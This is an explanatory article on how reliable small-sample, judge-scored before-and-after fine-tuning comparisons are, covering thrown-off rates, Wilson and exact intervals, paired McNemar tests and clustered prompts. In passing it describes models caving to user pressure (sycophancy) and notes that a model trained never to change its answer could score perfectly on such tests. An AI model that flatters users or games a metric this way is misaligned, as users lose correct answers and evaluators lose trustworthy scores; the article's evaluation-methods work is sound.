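# Before-and-after fine-tuning comparisons scored by one judge model on a small test set: how reliable they are

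## What a before-and-after comparison measures

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, often give worse answers when the prompt contains something like a false hint, an insult or a distracting passage. Developers try to make models less susceptible to this by fine-tuning them, which means training them further on a comparatively small set of examples. To find out whether the fine-tuning worked, a developer can measure how often the model goes wrong before and after it and report the difference.

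Many of these comparisons use small test sets, perhaps a few dozen or a few hundred prompts. Because human readers are slow and expensive, a second AI system often decides which responses count as failures. How much we can learn about the model from the resulting percentages depends on every step that produced them.

### From prompts to a percentage

A hypothetical developer has an assistant that gives in too easily to misleading or hostile users. The developer writes 50 test prompts, each combining a task the model should handle with a disturbance that might make it fail. The original model, or baseline, answers each prompt once. The developer then fine-tunes the model, and the fine-tuned version answers the same 50 prompts.

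That makes 100 responses to label. The developer passes each one to a judge model, a language model or trained classifier that reads the response and assigns one of two labels, called the verdict. The verdict is "thrown off" if the disturbance made the tested model abandon the behaviour it should have kept, and "not thrown off" otherwise. The thrown-off rate is the share of test prompts on which the verdict is "thrown off". Here the judge labels 18 of the baseline's responses thrown off (36%) and 9 of the fine-tuned model's (18%). The measured drop is the baseline rate minus the fine-tuned rate, here 18 percentage points.

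Since both models answered the same prompts, the developer can also match up the verdicts:

| | Fine-tuned model thrown off | Fine-tuned model not thrown off | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline thrown off | 5 | 13 | 18 |
| Baseline not thrown off | 4 | 28 | 32 |
| Total | 9 | 41 | 50 |

Going by the verdicts, fine-tuning fixed failures on 13 of the 50 prompts and introduced failures on 4. Both models fail on 5 prompts and neither fails on 28, so those 33 don't affect the difference between the two rates. The measured thrown-off rate fell by (13 − 4)/50 = 0.18, from 0.36 to 0.18. That halves the rate, but it is a net difference of only nine prompts. A paired test, which compares two models prompt by prompt, starts from these counts.

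### What the thrown-off rate counts

"Thrown-off rate" is a working label. Researchers measure the same kind of quantity under many names, usually with one particular disturbance in mind.

The effect of a misleading cue is perhaps the simplest thing to measure. In *Exploring Response Uncertainty in MLLMs*, Dang, Gao and colleagues (2024) asked models questions about images, then repeated each question with an added line such as "The true answer is {false option}". Their misleading rate is the share of initially correct answers that became wrong after the cue was added. Before fine-tuning, it averaged 67.19% across seventeen models for cues that named a false answer and 80.67% for subtler ones. After the researchers fine-tuned the twelve open-source models on 2,000 examples, those twelve averaged 6.97% and 32.77%. The questions were multiple-choice or true/false, so the researchers could score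 answers as right or wrong without needing a judge to interpret free text.

Social pressure is another common disturbance. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed conversations in which a model had already committed to an answer and the user then stated the opposite opinion, disputed the answer or insulted the model. Such studies usually report a flip rate. *SPINE* (2026) applies pressure over many turns and reports a collapse rate. *MisleadQA* (2026) uses a lure rate to measure the effect of misleading text in the prompt. Red-teaming researchers, who attack models to expose weaknesses, report an attack success rate.

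These rates are not interchangeable, even when their names sound alike. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) counts a flip only when the model adopts the user's suggested answer, whereas the abandon rate covers any move away from the correct answer. The denominators also differ. The lure rate in *MisleadQA* covers only items that the model under test answers correctly without the misleading text. This is sensible for a single model, because misleading text can't make it abandon a correct answer it didn't have. But fine-tuning may change which items the model gets right, in which case the before and after rates describe different sets of questions. *SPINE* keeps the items that a model gets wrong from the start and reports them alongside the later collapses, so that rates stay comparable between models. The developer with 50 prompts avoids the problem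 by dividing by 50 both times.

The phrase "behaviour it should keep" also matters because a model that changes its answer under pushback may be caving in or correcting a mistake. Huang and Zhang object that a single flip rate counts both alike. Models also change some answers without pressure. When Huang and Zhang deleted the user's challenge and asked again, one model changed up to 26% of its answers in the arithmetic part of the study. They therefore subtract the rate without the challenge from the rate with it.

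When a test defines a behavior loosely, fine-tuning can improve the score without making the model better. *Are You Sure?* (2023) pointed out that a model trained never to change its answer would get a perfect score on this type of test, whether its answers were right or wrong. A real drop in the rate of changed answers can therefore still leave users with an assistant that won't correct its mistakes.

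### The true drop and the measured drop

The developer does not care about these 50 prompts for their own sake. They stand in for all the misleading and hostile messages that users might send. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, makes this explicit by treating test questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions. The true drop is the difference in thrown-off rates that the developer would find by testing every relevant prompt and labelling every response correctly. (Since a model may respond differently each time it sees a prompt, the true rate also averages over the responses it could give.)

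A test set scored by a judge can differ from the ideal measurement in both its prompts and its labels. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. According to *New Report*, NIST's announcement of that work, the data can support a difference between two models on the fixed questions without supporting one across the population. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) separates the judge from an "oracle" that applies the intended definition of success without error. A developer wants to know what the oracle would find but has only the judge's verdicts.

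The true drop also depends on which prompts count as relevant, and that is a matter of judgment. In Huang and Zhang's experiments, a fairly confident opposing opinion raised GPT-5 mini's verdict-change rate by 38.1 points, while a mildly worded dispute raised it by 4.7. Across ten models, susceptibility to opinions was almost uncorrelated with susceptibility to disputes. So a test set full of stated opinions could show a large, real drop that doesn't predict how the model handles a user who just keeps objecting.

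Even with the population settled, the measured drop can differ from the true one for five reasons. The 50 prompts may, by chance, suit one of the two models better than the wider population would. Models usually pick their words partly at random, so a second run on the same prompts could produce different counts. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* says evaluators often ignore this randomness. If the developer selected prompts because the baseline had failed on them, or selected the best-scoring of several fine-tuned versions, some of the drop comes from that selection. Training also involves chance, so the same data with a different random seed might have produced a more or less reliable model. Finally, the judge makes mistakes, and their number or kind may differ between the two models' responses.

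### Random error and bias

Statisticians sort errors of this sort by what would happen if someone repeated the whole measurement many times:

measured drop = true drop + bias + random error

Bias is the gap between the truth and the average result from many repetitions of the comparison. Random error is the distance between a single result and that average. Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical research, makes the same distinction, saying that bias would make replications wrong on average and random error would make their results vary.

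*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) illustrates random error with two models that correctly answer 50 and 52 out of 100 true-or-false questions. Even if each model always answers a given question the same way, a different draw of 100 questions would typically change its count by about 5, so the draw alone could easily produce a lead of 2. Halving this kind of error takes about four times as many questions.

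More data helps only if it is the right kind. Asking the same 50 prompts ten times each averages out the randomness in the responses, but not the chance involved in choosing those prompts. Ten thousand prompts would give a precise estimate of how one fine-tuned model behaves, but the developer would still have only one training run. One run may be enough for a claim about the particular model about to go into service, but it is a sample of one for a claim that the training method works.

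Adding more data does not reduce bias. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case with two systems that each give in to half of the attacks. The judge labels 80% of responses correctly for each system, but its sensitivity and specificity differ between the two. On average, its errors lower one system's reported attack success rate to 46% and raise the other's to 60%. With 50 prompts, the measured gap would vary around 14 points, and with 50,000 it would be very close to 14 points, even though the true gap is zero. Selection can cause the same problem, because a developer who keeps adding prompts chosen for the baseline's failures keeps adding the same bias.

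### Confidence intervals and p-values

A confidence interval, one of two standard tools for describing random error, is a range around the measured value, calculated from the data. The usual version is the 95% interval. If many developers repeated the comparison with fresh prompts and the calculation's assumptions held, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true drop. A wide interval means the data are compatible with very different true drops.

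A p-value is calculated by assuming a specific hypothesis, usually that there is no effect. Here, it is the probability of getting a result at least as far from zero as the one observed if the true drop were zero and all the other assumptions held. A small p-value means the data would be unusual if nothing had changed. By convention, many researchers call a result "statistically significant" when the p-value is 0.05 or less.

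*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) describes two medical trials that both find a difference of 3 between treatments. The standard error, which is the typical size of the random error, is 2 in the first trial and 1 in the second. The p-values are 0.13 and 0.003, and the 95% intervals run from about −0.9 to 6.9 and from about 1.0 to 5.0. Someone who looked only at significance would conclude that the trials disagree, although they found the same effect and differ only in precision. This is easier to see from the intervals, which contain the effect sizes that would have a p-value above 0.05 if tested as the hypothesis.

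P-values and confidence intervals are both easy to misread. A p-value is calculated on the assumption that the fine-tuning did nothing, so a p-value of 0.03 does not mean that there is a 3% chance that it did nothing. The 95% in a 95% confidence interval describes how often the method produces intervals that contain the true value over many uses. Any one interval either contains the true drop or misses it, so 95% is not the chance that a particular interval contains it. The review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* found that a high proportion of people in the studies it covered still overstate how certain an interval is.

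The assumptions are the bigger worry when a comparison relies on a judge model. Greenland and colleagues stress that a p-value tests every assumption behind the calculation at once, and that a small one does not identify which assumption failed. It may be small because the fine-tuning worked, because the developer reported only the best of several attempts, or because the judge treated the two models differently. In the example of the biased judge above, rates of 46% and 60% give a p-value of roughly 0.16 in a simple two-sample test with 50 independent responses from each system. With 1,000 from each, the same rates give a p-value below one in a billion, even though there is no real difference between the systems. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) also argue, in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, that the usual interval formulas are inadequate for test sets with fewer than a few hundred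 items.

The developer with 50 prompts is well below that number, has one training run, and has no human labels to compare with the judge's. If someone labelled every response correctly, would the fine-tuned model also give way less often across all the prompts the developer did not test, and would the drop be anywhere near the 18 points the developer measured?

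## Sampling noise in a rate measured on few prompts

The developer's rates of 36% and 18% each come from 50 prompts, and a different 50 would probably have given somewhat different rates. This sampling noise is fairly easy to calculate for a single rate, although the most common formula works badly on test sets this small.

### The standard error of a rate

With one response per prompt, each prompt adds either one failure or none to the count. If a share p of n independent prompts throw the model off, the standard error of that share is

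standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For the baseline this is √(0.36 × 0.64/50), or 6.8 percentage points. For the fine-tuned model it is √(0.18 × 0.82/50), or 5.4 points.

The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured rate. This range is justified because the average of many independent draws approximately follows a normal distribution (the central limit theorem), and about 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. Miller recommends this interval for evaluations with many questions. The developer's intervals are 23% to 49% for the baseline and 7% to 29% for the fine-tuned model. Shrinking the baseline's margin from 13 points to 3 would take nearly 1,000 prompts.

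### Why the usual interval fails on small test sets

When failures are rare, the normal curve fits the failure count poorly. The curve is smooth and symmetrical, but the count takes only whole values, and its distribution is lopsided because it can't fall below zero. The formula also uses the measured rate to estimate the sampling error. If a developer happens to draw an easy set of prompts, the measured rate is too low, and because p(1 − p) shrinks as p approaches zero, the interval around it is too narrow as well.

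For example, the normal interval for the fine-tuned model's rate stops at 28.6%, so it excludes a true rate of 30% even though the measured rate of 18% is consistent with it. If the true rate were 30%, the standard error would be 6.5 points, and 18% would be 1.85 standard errors too low, which is within the interval's own cutoff of 1.96.

An interval method's coverage is the share of its intervals that contain the true value. Under the binomial distribution, the normal interval for 50 prompts has a coverage of about 95% if the true rate is 18%, 92% if it is 36%, and only 64% if it is 2%. Coverage is so low at 2% because the model then has a 36% chance of producing no failures on the 50 prompts, in which case the formula returns an interval from 0% to 0%, which excludes the true rate.

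Bowyer and colleagues measured coverage more broadly with simulated evaluations. They drew 100 true success rates uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and for each generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). This gave 80,000 simulated evaluations, and they repeated the experiment five times. Since they knew the true rate behind every dataset, they could count how often each type of interval contained it.

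Even with 100 questions, the 95% normal interval covered the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and its coverage was worse on smaller sets. The bootstrap also did poorly. It draws new samples from the observed results, with replacement, and uses the spread of the resampled rates as the interval. It is popular because it needs no formula, but it can't produce outcomes that the original sample lacked, so if none of the 50 responses failed, no resample will contain a failure. The Wilson interval and a simple Bayesian interval stayed close to their intended coverage at all four sizes.

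The design somewhat favours the Bayesian interval, which assumes that all rates between 0 and 1 are equally likely, because the researchers generated the data the same way. When they generated rates from other distributions, the Bayesian intervals were too wide on small sets, though this problem faded fairly quickly as the sets grew. The evidence against the normal and bootstrap intervals doesn't depend on that assumption. In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, Anglin (2026) simulated fixed true rates from 0.5 to 0.95 with 10 to 250 texts, and the normal interval and the basic bootstrap were again the least accurate. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) also warns against bootstrap intervals for evaluations with fewer than 100 items, based on separate simulations.

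### Intervals that work with 50 prompts

The Wilson interval repairs the mistake in the 30% example. For every possible true rate, it asks whether the measured rate lies within 1.96 standard errors, using the standard error that goes with that true rate. The interval contains all the rates that pass. Solving for its two ends gives

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

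As Anglin explains, the centre of this interval is the rate you would get by adding about four imaginary observations, half of them failures. This pulls the centre towards 50%, strongly in a small sample but very little as the sample grows large. For the fine-tuned model, whose measured rate is 18%, the centre is 20.3%.

The exact interval, also called the Clopper-Pearson interval, uses the binomial distribution directly. It guarantees at least 95% coverage but is usually wider than necessary. The Bayesian interval is based on the assumption that every rate is equally likely before testing. After f failures on n prompts, the updated probabilities follow a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + f and 1 + n − f, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. Unlike a confidence interval, it has a 95% probability of containing the true rate, if one accepts the starting assumption.

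| Method | 18 of 50 | 9 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 23–49% | 7–29% | 0–0% |
| Wilson | 24–50% | 10–31% | 0–7% |
| Exact | 23–51% | 9–31% | 0–7% |
| Bayesian, uniform start | 24–50% | 10–31% | 0–7% |

For the developer's counts, the choice of method moves the ends of the interval by no more than about three points. The baseline's interval is 26 points wide because there are only 50 prompts. The two models' intervals overlap, but this does not settle whether the rate fell, because both models answered the same prompts, which a paired standard error takes into account.

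Intervals this wide can account for differences that look meaningful. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* re-examined a study by Mirzadeh and colleagues, who had rewritten 100 maths problems in 50 versions and thought it noteworthy that models' scores varied between them. The small model Llama 3 8B scored 74% on the original problems and between roughly 69% and 81% on the rewritten sets. The Wilson interval for 74 correct answers out of 100 runs from 65% to 82%, so this is about as much variation as one should expect from chance.

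### When the model never fails

The column for 0 of 50 matters because developers fine-tune a model to bring its thrown-off rate close to zero. A test with no failures looks like the best possible result, and it also looks certain because the normal interval has zero width there.

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures on n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. A two-sided 95% interval allows 2.5% for error at each end, so when no failures are observed, its exact upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 2.5%. For 50 prompts, (1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.025 gives p = 7.1%, so a model that fails on about one prompt in 14 could still pass the whole test. A developer who only wants an upper limit can put the full 5% at that end, which gives 5.8%. Bringing the two-sided limit below 1% takes about 370 prompts without a failure.

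In *LatentMD* (2026), a benchmark for formatting errors in text written by language models, one model made no errors of a particular kind on about 180 prompts. The benchmark reports this as 0.0% with a Wilson interval of 0.0% to 2.1%. A bootstrap interval would have zero width in this case. Anglin proposes a correction that avoids this by adding one artificial success and one artificial failure to the data before resampling.

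### Asking each prompt more than once

So far, each model has answered each prompt once, but it might answer differently the next time. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) examined this in models' refusals of harmful requests. At temperature 1.0, a setting that makes responses fairly random, decisions flipped between samples of the same prompt at an average rate of 19.4%. Classifying each prompt by a single response put 7.6% of them in the wrong category. Some of these errors cancel out in an overall rate, but they still add noise.

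Miller separates this noise from the noise in the choice of prompts. Each prompt has its own probability of throwing the model off, and these probabilities differ between prompts. Even on one prompt, the result varies from response to response. With K responses per prompt, the squared standard error of the overall rate is

(variance between prompts + average variance within a prompt/K) / n

When K is 1, the two variances add up to p(1 − p) regardless of how large each one is, so the intervals in the table already include the randomness of the responses.

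Collecting more responses per prompt helps only to the extent that the variance comes from differences between responses to the same prompt, rather than between prompts. If the baseline always fails on some prompts and never on the others, a second response to the same prompt adds no information. If it fails on every prompt 36% of the time, ten responses to each of 50 prompts give as precise an estimate as one response to each of 500. If each source contributes half of the variance, ten responses per prompt would reduce the baseline's standard error from 6.8 points to 5.0. A thousand responses per prompt would only reduce it to 4.8, which the developer could also achieve with one response to each of 100 prompts.

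Sampling more responses per prompt reduces the total variance only up to a limit, because K divides only the variance within prompts. Miller works through a case in which prompts' probabilities are evenly spread between 0 and 1. Two responses per prompt cut the total variance by a third, four cut it by half, and six by five-ninths, but no number of responses can cut it by more than two-thirds. He advises stopping once the variance within prompts, divided by K, is small compared with the variance between them. On a multiple-choice test where the model answers in its first word, the developer can skip sampling and use the probability that the model assigns to each option. This isn't possible on a test that needs a judge to read free text.

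Averaging can often remove a lot of the noise in real evaluations. Wang compared the noise from random variation in responses with the noise from the choice of questions on many benchmarks, and found that response randomness usually contributed more to the noise in differences between two models. These benchmarks all had correct answers, so the balance may be different for a thrown-off rate.

Some evaluators run the whole test several times and report the spread of the results as the error bar. Wang considers this incorrect if the aim is to learn about the model's general ability, because every run uses the same questions. If the developer's baseline scored 36%, 34% and 38% in three runs, the spread would measure only the randomness of its responses, not how much its score might change on 50 other prompts.

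### Why a lower temperature does not help

It may seem easier to remove the randomness at its source by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how far chance enters into the choice of words. At temperature 0, the model always takes the most probable next word, at least in principle. (In practice some variation remains: *The Instability of Safety* still found a flip rate of 7.8%.)

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. Suppose the model answers a true-or-false test with a single word, and the prompts' probabilities of failure are again evenly spread between 0 and 1. At temperature 0, the model never fails a prompt it used to fail 40% of the time, and always fails one it used to fail 60% of the time. The variance within prompts disappears, but the variance between prompts triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. With one response per prompt, the total variance is unchanged.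 Collecting more responses per prompt can no longer reduce it, because all of the variance is now between prompts. Wang observed something similar on CRUXEval, a benchmark for understanding computer code. Most of the noise came from the responses at a temperature of 0.8 and from the questions at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same.

Changing the temperature can also change the failure rate itself. Suppose the prompts' probabilities of failure are spread evenly between 0 and two-thirds, which is one of Miller's examples reversed to count failures. The average failure rate is then 33%. At temperature 0, only the prompts with a probability above one-half still cause failures, so the rate drops to 25% without any retraining. A developer should therefore test at the temperature users will get, and use the same temperature before and after fine-tuning.

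### Prompts that are not independent

All the formulas so far assume that each prompt is a separate draw. Small test sets often break this assumption, because the quickest way to get 50 prompts is to think of ten situations and write each one in five ways. If the baseline model gives in to an angry customer who demands a refund, it will probably give in to the same customer in slightly different words. The developer therefore learns less from the five paraphrases than from five unrelated prompts.

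Statisticians call such a group a cluster, and Miller recommends a clustered standard error for tests that contain them. For each cluster, the developer takes the number of failures and subtracts the number that the overall rate would predict. The formula then comes to

clustered standard error = √(sum of the squared differences) / n

Suppose the baseline's 18 failures include all five versions of three situations, three versions of a fourth, and none of the other six. At a rate of 36%, we would expect 1.8 failures per situation. The differences are 3.2 for three of the situations, 1.2 for one and −1.8 for six, and the squares of all ten add up to 51.6. The clustered standard error is √51.6/50, or 14.4 points, more than twice the 6.8 points from the simple formula. The 50 prompts therefore provide little more information than ten unrelated prompts would.

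Miller computed both standard errors for real models on three benchmarks. DROP has several questions about each passage, and its clustered standard error was 3.05 times the simple one. Because precision grows only with the square root of the number of questions, DROP's more than 9,000 questions gave about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. On MGSM, which contains the same maths problems in several languages, the ratio was 1.88. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 1.10, so grouped questions don't always matter much, and a developer has to calculate the ratio to find out whether they do.

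Several responses to the same prompt also form a cluster. If the developer collects ten responses to each of the 50 prompts and treats them as 500 independent results, the baseline's standard error appears to be 2.1 points, when in the earlier example with equal variances it is 5.0. Averaging the responses to each prompt first, then calculating the standard error from the 50 averages, corrects this. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) tests how models play strategic games, using repeated trials that share the same prompts. Intervals that allowed for the shared prompts were typically 4.1 times as wide as Wilson intervals that did not. The problem is worst with very few prompts and very many responses. Eight prompts with 100 responses each produce 800 verdicts but provide very little evidence about how the model would perform on a ninth prompt.

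### How many prompts are enough for the simple formula?

Miller agrees with Bowyer and colleagues that evaluations need error bars and that there is little reason to bootstrap a simple rate, but they disagree about the normal interval. Miller considers the central limit theorem adequate for any evaluation with a large number of questions, and he suggests that new evaluations should have at least 1,000. Bowyer and colleagues warn against relying on the theorem for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, and they argue that many specialised tests will never be that large. Wang applies the theorem above 100 questions, but at 100 the simulated 95% intervals covered the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

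If the prompts are independent and the rate is not near 0% or 100%, the choice between the Wilson and normal intervals matters little beyond a few hundred prompts. With 9 failures on 50 prompts, both ends of the Wilson interval are a little over two percentage points higher than those of the normal interval. With 90 failures on 500 prompts, the difference is about a quarter of a point. Since the Wilson interval is no worse on large test sets and takes one line of code, there is no good reason to use the normal interval on small ones.

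The disagreement is more serious when prompts are clustered, because the number of clusters then has to be large. DROP has 588 passages and MGSM has 250 problems, while the developer in the example above has ten situations. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of small clustered tests, even Miller's clustered standard error gave intervals with the wrong coverage, and only a Bayesian model that estimates how much the clusters differ came close to the intended coverage. The simulations favour that model, since the researchers generated the clusters in the way it assumes. But Anglin also finds that grouped texts need a multiplier larger than 1.96 as well as a correct standard error. With ten clusters, the standard adjustment raises the multiplier to 2.26, and the baseline's margin of error becomes 33 points in either direction.

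Rare failures make the normal interval unreliable at any test set size, so Bowyer and colleagues decline to name a number of prompts above which it is safe. If a fine-tuned model fails on one prompt out of 500, the upper limit is 0.6% for the normal interval and 1.1% for the Wilson interval.

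## Comparing two models on the same prompts

The developer has an interval for each model's thrown-off rate but wants to know how much the rate fell. Because both models answered the same 50 prompts, the developer can compare the results prompt by prompt. This usually gives a more precise estimate of the drop than treating the two rates as if they came from separate tests.

### Why the verdicts should stay in pairs

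Some prompts are harder than others. If the developer happened to write an unusually hard set, both models' rates will be too high, and subtracting one from the other cancels part of the error. Miller gives a formula for the standard error of the difference that takes this into account:

standard error of the drop = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂)

SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two rates, and r is the correlation between the two models' verdicts across prompts. If the models had answered different prompts, r would be zero, and the developer's standard errors of 6.8 and 5.4 points would combine to 8.7. The actual correlation is 0.19, which reduces the combined error to 7.8. To get about the same precision from an unpaired test, the developer would need 11 or 12 more prompts.

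The gain can be much larger. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, made 40 comparisons between open models on public benchmarks. The median comparison needed 2.15 times fewer questions with a paired analysis than with an unpaired one. (Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, but Miller's sample-size formula is also paired.) The two models' verdicts correlate only because both models tend to find the same questions difficult. Random variation in one model's responses is independent of the other's, so it limits the gain.

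In the developer's matched verdicts, fine-tuning fixed 13 failures and introduced 4. Only these 17 discordant pairs, the prompts on which the two models received different verdicts, provide evidence about which model does better.

### The exact McNemar test

McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, is used to check whether the discordant pairs are split more unevenly than chance would explain. If fine-tuning had left the true thrown-off rate unchanged, a randomly chosen prompt would be as likely to go from failure to success as from success to failure, so each of the 17 discordant pairs would be like a fair coin toss.

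Seventeen tosses have 2¹⁷ = 131,072 equally likely sequences. The number with at most four "introduced" results is

1 + 17 + 136 + 680 + 2,380 = 3,214

This is 2.45% of all sequences. A split of 4 against 13 in the other direction would have been just as surprising, so the exact test doubles the figure, giving a p-value of 0.049. This is just below the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

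Suppose someone rereads one of the 13 "fixed" responses and decides that the judge model was wrong and the fine-tuned model was thrown off after all. The split becomes 12 against 4, and the measured drop shrinks from 18 points to 16. Of the 65,536 possible sequences of 16 tosses, 2,517 have at most four "introduced" results. The two-sided p-value is now 0.077, so changing one verdict out of 100 has made the result non-significant.

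The correction changes the evidence only slightly, even though the p-value jumps. If the developer considers every possible balance between fixes and breaks equally likely before the test, the probability that fine-tuning fixes more prompts than it breaks is 98.5% for the original split and 97.5% after the correction. The p-value jumps because the counts are whole numbers. With 16 discordant pairs, the exact test can give 0.021 (for 13 against 3) or 0.077 (for 12 against 4), but nothing in between.

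### Which version of the test to use

These jumps also make the exact test stricter than its nominal significance level. With 16 discordant pairs, a result is significant only if the split is 13 to 3 or more lopsided, which would happen 2.1% of the time if fine-tuning did nothing. The risk of a false alarm is therefore less than half the 5% the developer accepted, and the test misses more real improvements as a result.

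Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated how often several versions of the test would give false alarms in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. The exact test's false-alarm rate averaged 2.0% and never exceeded 3.7%. They recommend the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. Its false-alarm rate stayed below 5% in every scenario. The asymptotic version, which replaces the exact test's coin-toss calculation with a normal curve, exceeded 5% in 29% of scenarios but never went above 5.4%. An older variant of the asymptotic version adds a "continuity correction", which makes it about as strict as the exact test.

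| Version | p-value for 13 against 4 | p-value for 12 against 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.049 | 0.077 |
| Continuity-corrected | 0.052 | 0.080 |
| Mid-p | 0.031 | 0.049 |
| Asymptotic | 0.029 | 0.046 |

Fagerland and colleagues advise against the exact and continuity-corrected versions in all situations, but researchers who evaluate language models still use both. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) uses the exact test to compare its Yiddish language model with Llama 3.1 8B, and *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses the continuity correction. The exact test is a reasonable choice for a developer who wants a guaranteed limit on false alarms, while the mid-p test is more likely to detect a real difference with 50 prompts. The developer has to choose before seeing the verdicts. Otherwise, the developer could decide whether the corrected split of 12 against 4 is significant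 by picking the version of the test.

### An interval for the drop

McNemar's test doesn't measure the size of the drop. If the same 13 fixes and 4 new failures had come from 500 prompts, the p-value would still be 0.049, but the drop would be only 1.8 points. Prompts on which the models agree give no evidence about which model is better, but they affect the size of the difference.

To get a confidence interval, the developer can score each prompt +1 if fine-tuning fixed it, −1 if fine-tuning introduced a failure and 0 otherwise. The average score is the measured drop, and its standard error is

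√(fixed + introduced − (fixed − introduced)²/n) / n

The developer's standard error is √(17 − 81/50)/50, or 7.8 points, the same as from Miller's formula. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives an interval from about 3 to 33 points, compared with about 1 to 35 from the unpaired calculation.

This simple interval relies on the normal curve and can fail on small tests for the same reason as the normal interval for a single rate. If the two models agree on every prompt, it has zero width. Newcombe (1998), in *Improved Confidence Intervals for the Difference Between Binomial Proportions*, calculated its coverage for 9,100 combinations of sample size and true rates, with 10 to 100 pairs. On average, the nominal 95% interval contained the true difference only 85% of the time. Many of these combinations would produce very few discordant pairs, so coverage should be better in a case like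 the developer's. Newcombe's preferred simple method combines the Wilson intervals for the two rates and adjusts for their correlation. Its coverage averaged 97% and never fell below 90%. For the developer, it gives an interval of 1.8 to 33.1 points.

Bonett and Price (2012), in *Adjusted Wald Confidence Interval for a Difference of Binomial Proportions*, propose an easier method, which they report performs about as well as the best available ones. The developer adds one to the number of fixed prompts, one to the number of introduced failures and two to the total number of prompts, then uses the simple formula. With the adjusted counts of 14, 5 and 52, the interval runs from 1.6 to 33.0 points. After the corrected verdict, it runs from almost exactly zero to 31 points.

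Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval that estimates both models' rates and the correlation between their verdicts. In their simulations with as few as three questions, it came much closer to its intended coverage than the normal and bootstrap intervals did, though the design of the simulations again favours the Bayesian method. It also requires drawing thousands of random samples, whereas a developer can work out the Bonett–Price interval on a pocket calculator. With 17 discordant pairs, I expect the choice between good methods to matter much less than the number of prompts.

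The same two rates can also come from very different tables:

| Both fail | Fixed | Introduced | Neither fails | Exact p-value | Simple 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 0 | 32 | 0.004 | 7 to 29 points |
| 5 | 13 | 4 | 28 | 0.049 | 3 to 33 points |
| 0 | 18 | 9 | 23 | 0.12 | −2 to 38 points |

In all three rows the rate falls from 36% to 18%. A reader who sees only those percentages cannot tell whether fine-tuning fixed nine prompts and broke none, or fixed 18 and broke nine others. Developers should therefore publish the four counts.

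### Why overlapping intervals do not settle the matter

The interval for the drop excludes zero, even though the Wilson intervals for the two models, 24–50% and 10–31%, overlap between 24% and 31%. Readers often misread this overlap as a sign that the difference could easily be due to chance.

An unpaired comparison is significant at the 5% level if the rates differ by more than 1.96 × √(SE₁² + SE₂²), which is 17 points here. Pairing lowers the threshold to 15.4 points. The measured drop of 18 points exceeds both, even though the two normal intervals overlap. The intervals would be separate only if the rates differed by more than 1.96 × (SE₁ + SE₂), or 24 points. That threshold is too strict because independent errors partly cancel, and it would be right only if the errors in the two rates tended to go in opposite directions.

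Requiring the two intervals not to overlap is therefore a much stricter test than it appears. With two unrelated samples and equal standard errors, it means requiring a p-value below about 0.006. Still, if two normal intervals don't overlap, the interval for the drop will exclude zero, because the standard error of the drop can never exceed SE₁ + SE₂.

### Several responses per prompt

McNemar's test needs one verdict per model for each prompt. If each model answers every prompt ten times, the developer can instead calculate each model's failure rate on each prompt and subtract one from the other. The standard error of the drop is the standard deviation of these 50 differences divided by √50.

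Some researchers instead combine the responses to each prompt into a single verdict. *DRBENCHER* (2026), a benchmark for AI research agents, takes a majority vote over three runs of each question and then applies McNemar's test to 268 questions. This is valid for comparing majority votes, but a user normally gets one response. Suppose fine-tuning lowers the chance of failure from 40% to 20% on every prompt. The majority vote of three responses would fail on about 35% of prompts before fine-tuning and 10% after it. The measured drop would average 25 points, but users would experience a drop of 20.

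### Prompts that come in clusters

Five versions of the same situation don't provide five independent comparisons, even when the scores are paired. The developer again needs a standard error clustered by situation, this time calculated from the changes in score.

Suppose the 50 prompts describe ten situations in five versions each. Fine-tuning fixes all five versions of two situations and three versions of a third, causes four new failures in a fourth, and changes nothing in the other six. The net fixes per situation are 5, 5, 3, −4 and six zeros, which average 0.9. The squared differences from that average add up to 66.9, so the clustered standard error is √66.9/50, or 16.4 points. With the multiplier of 2.26 for ten clusters, the interval runs from −19 to 55 points. The same 13 fixes and 4 new failures now provide hardly any evidence of a general improvement, because they all come from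 four situations.

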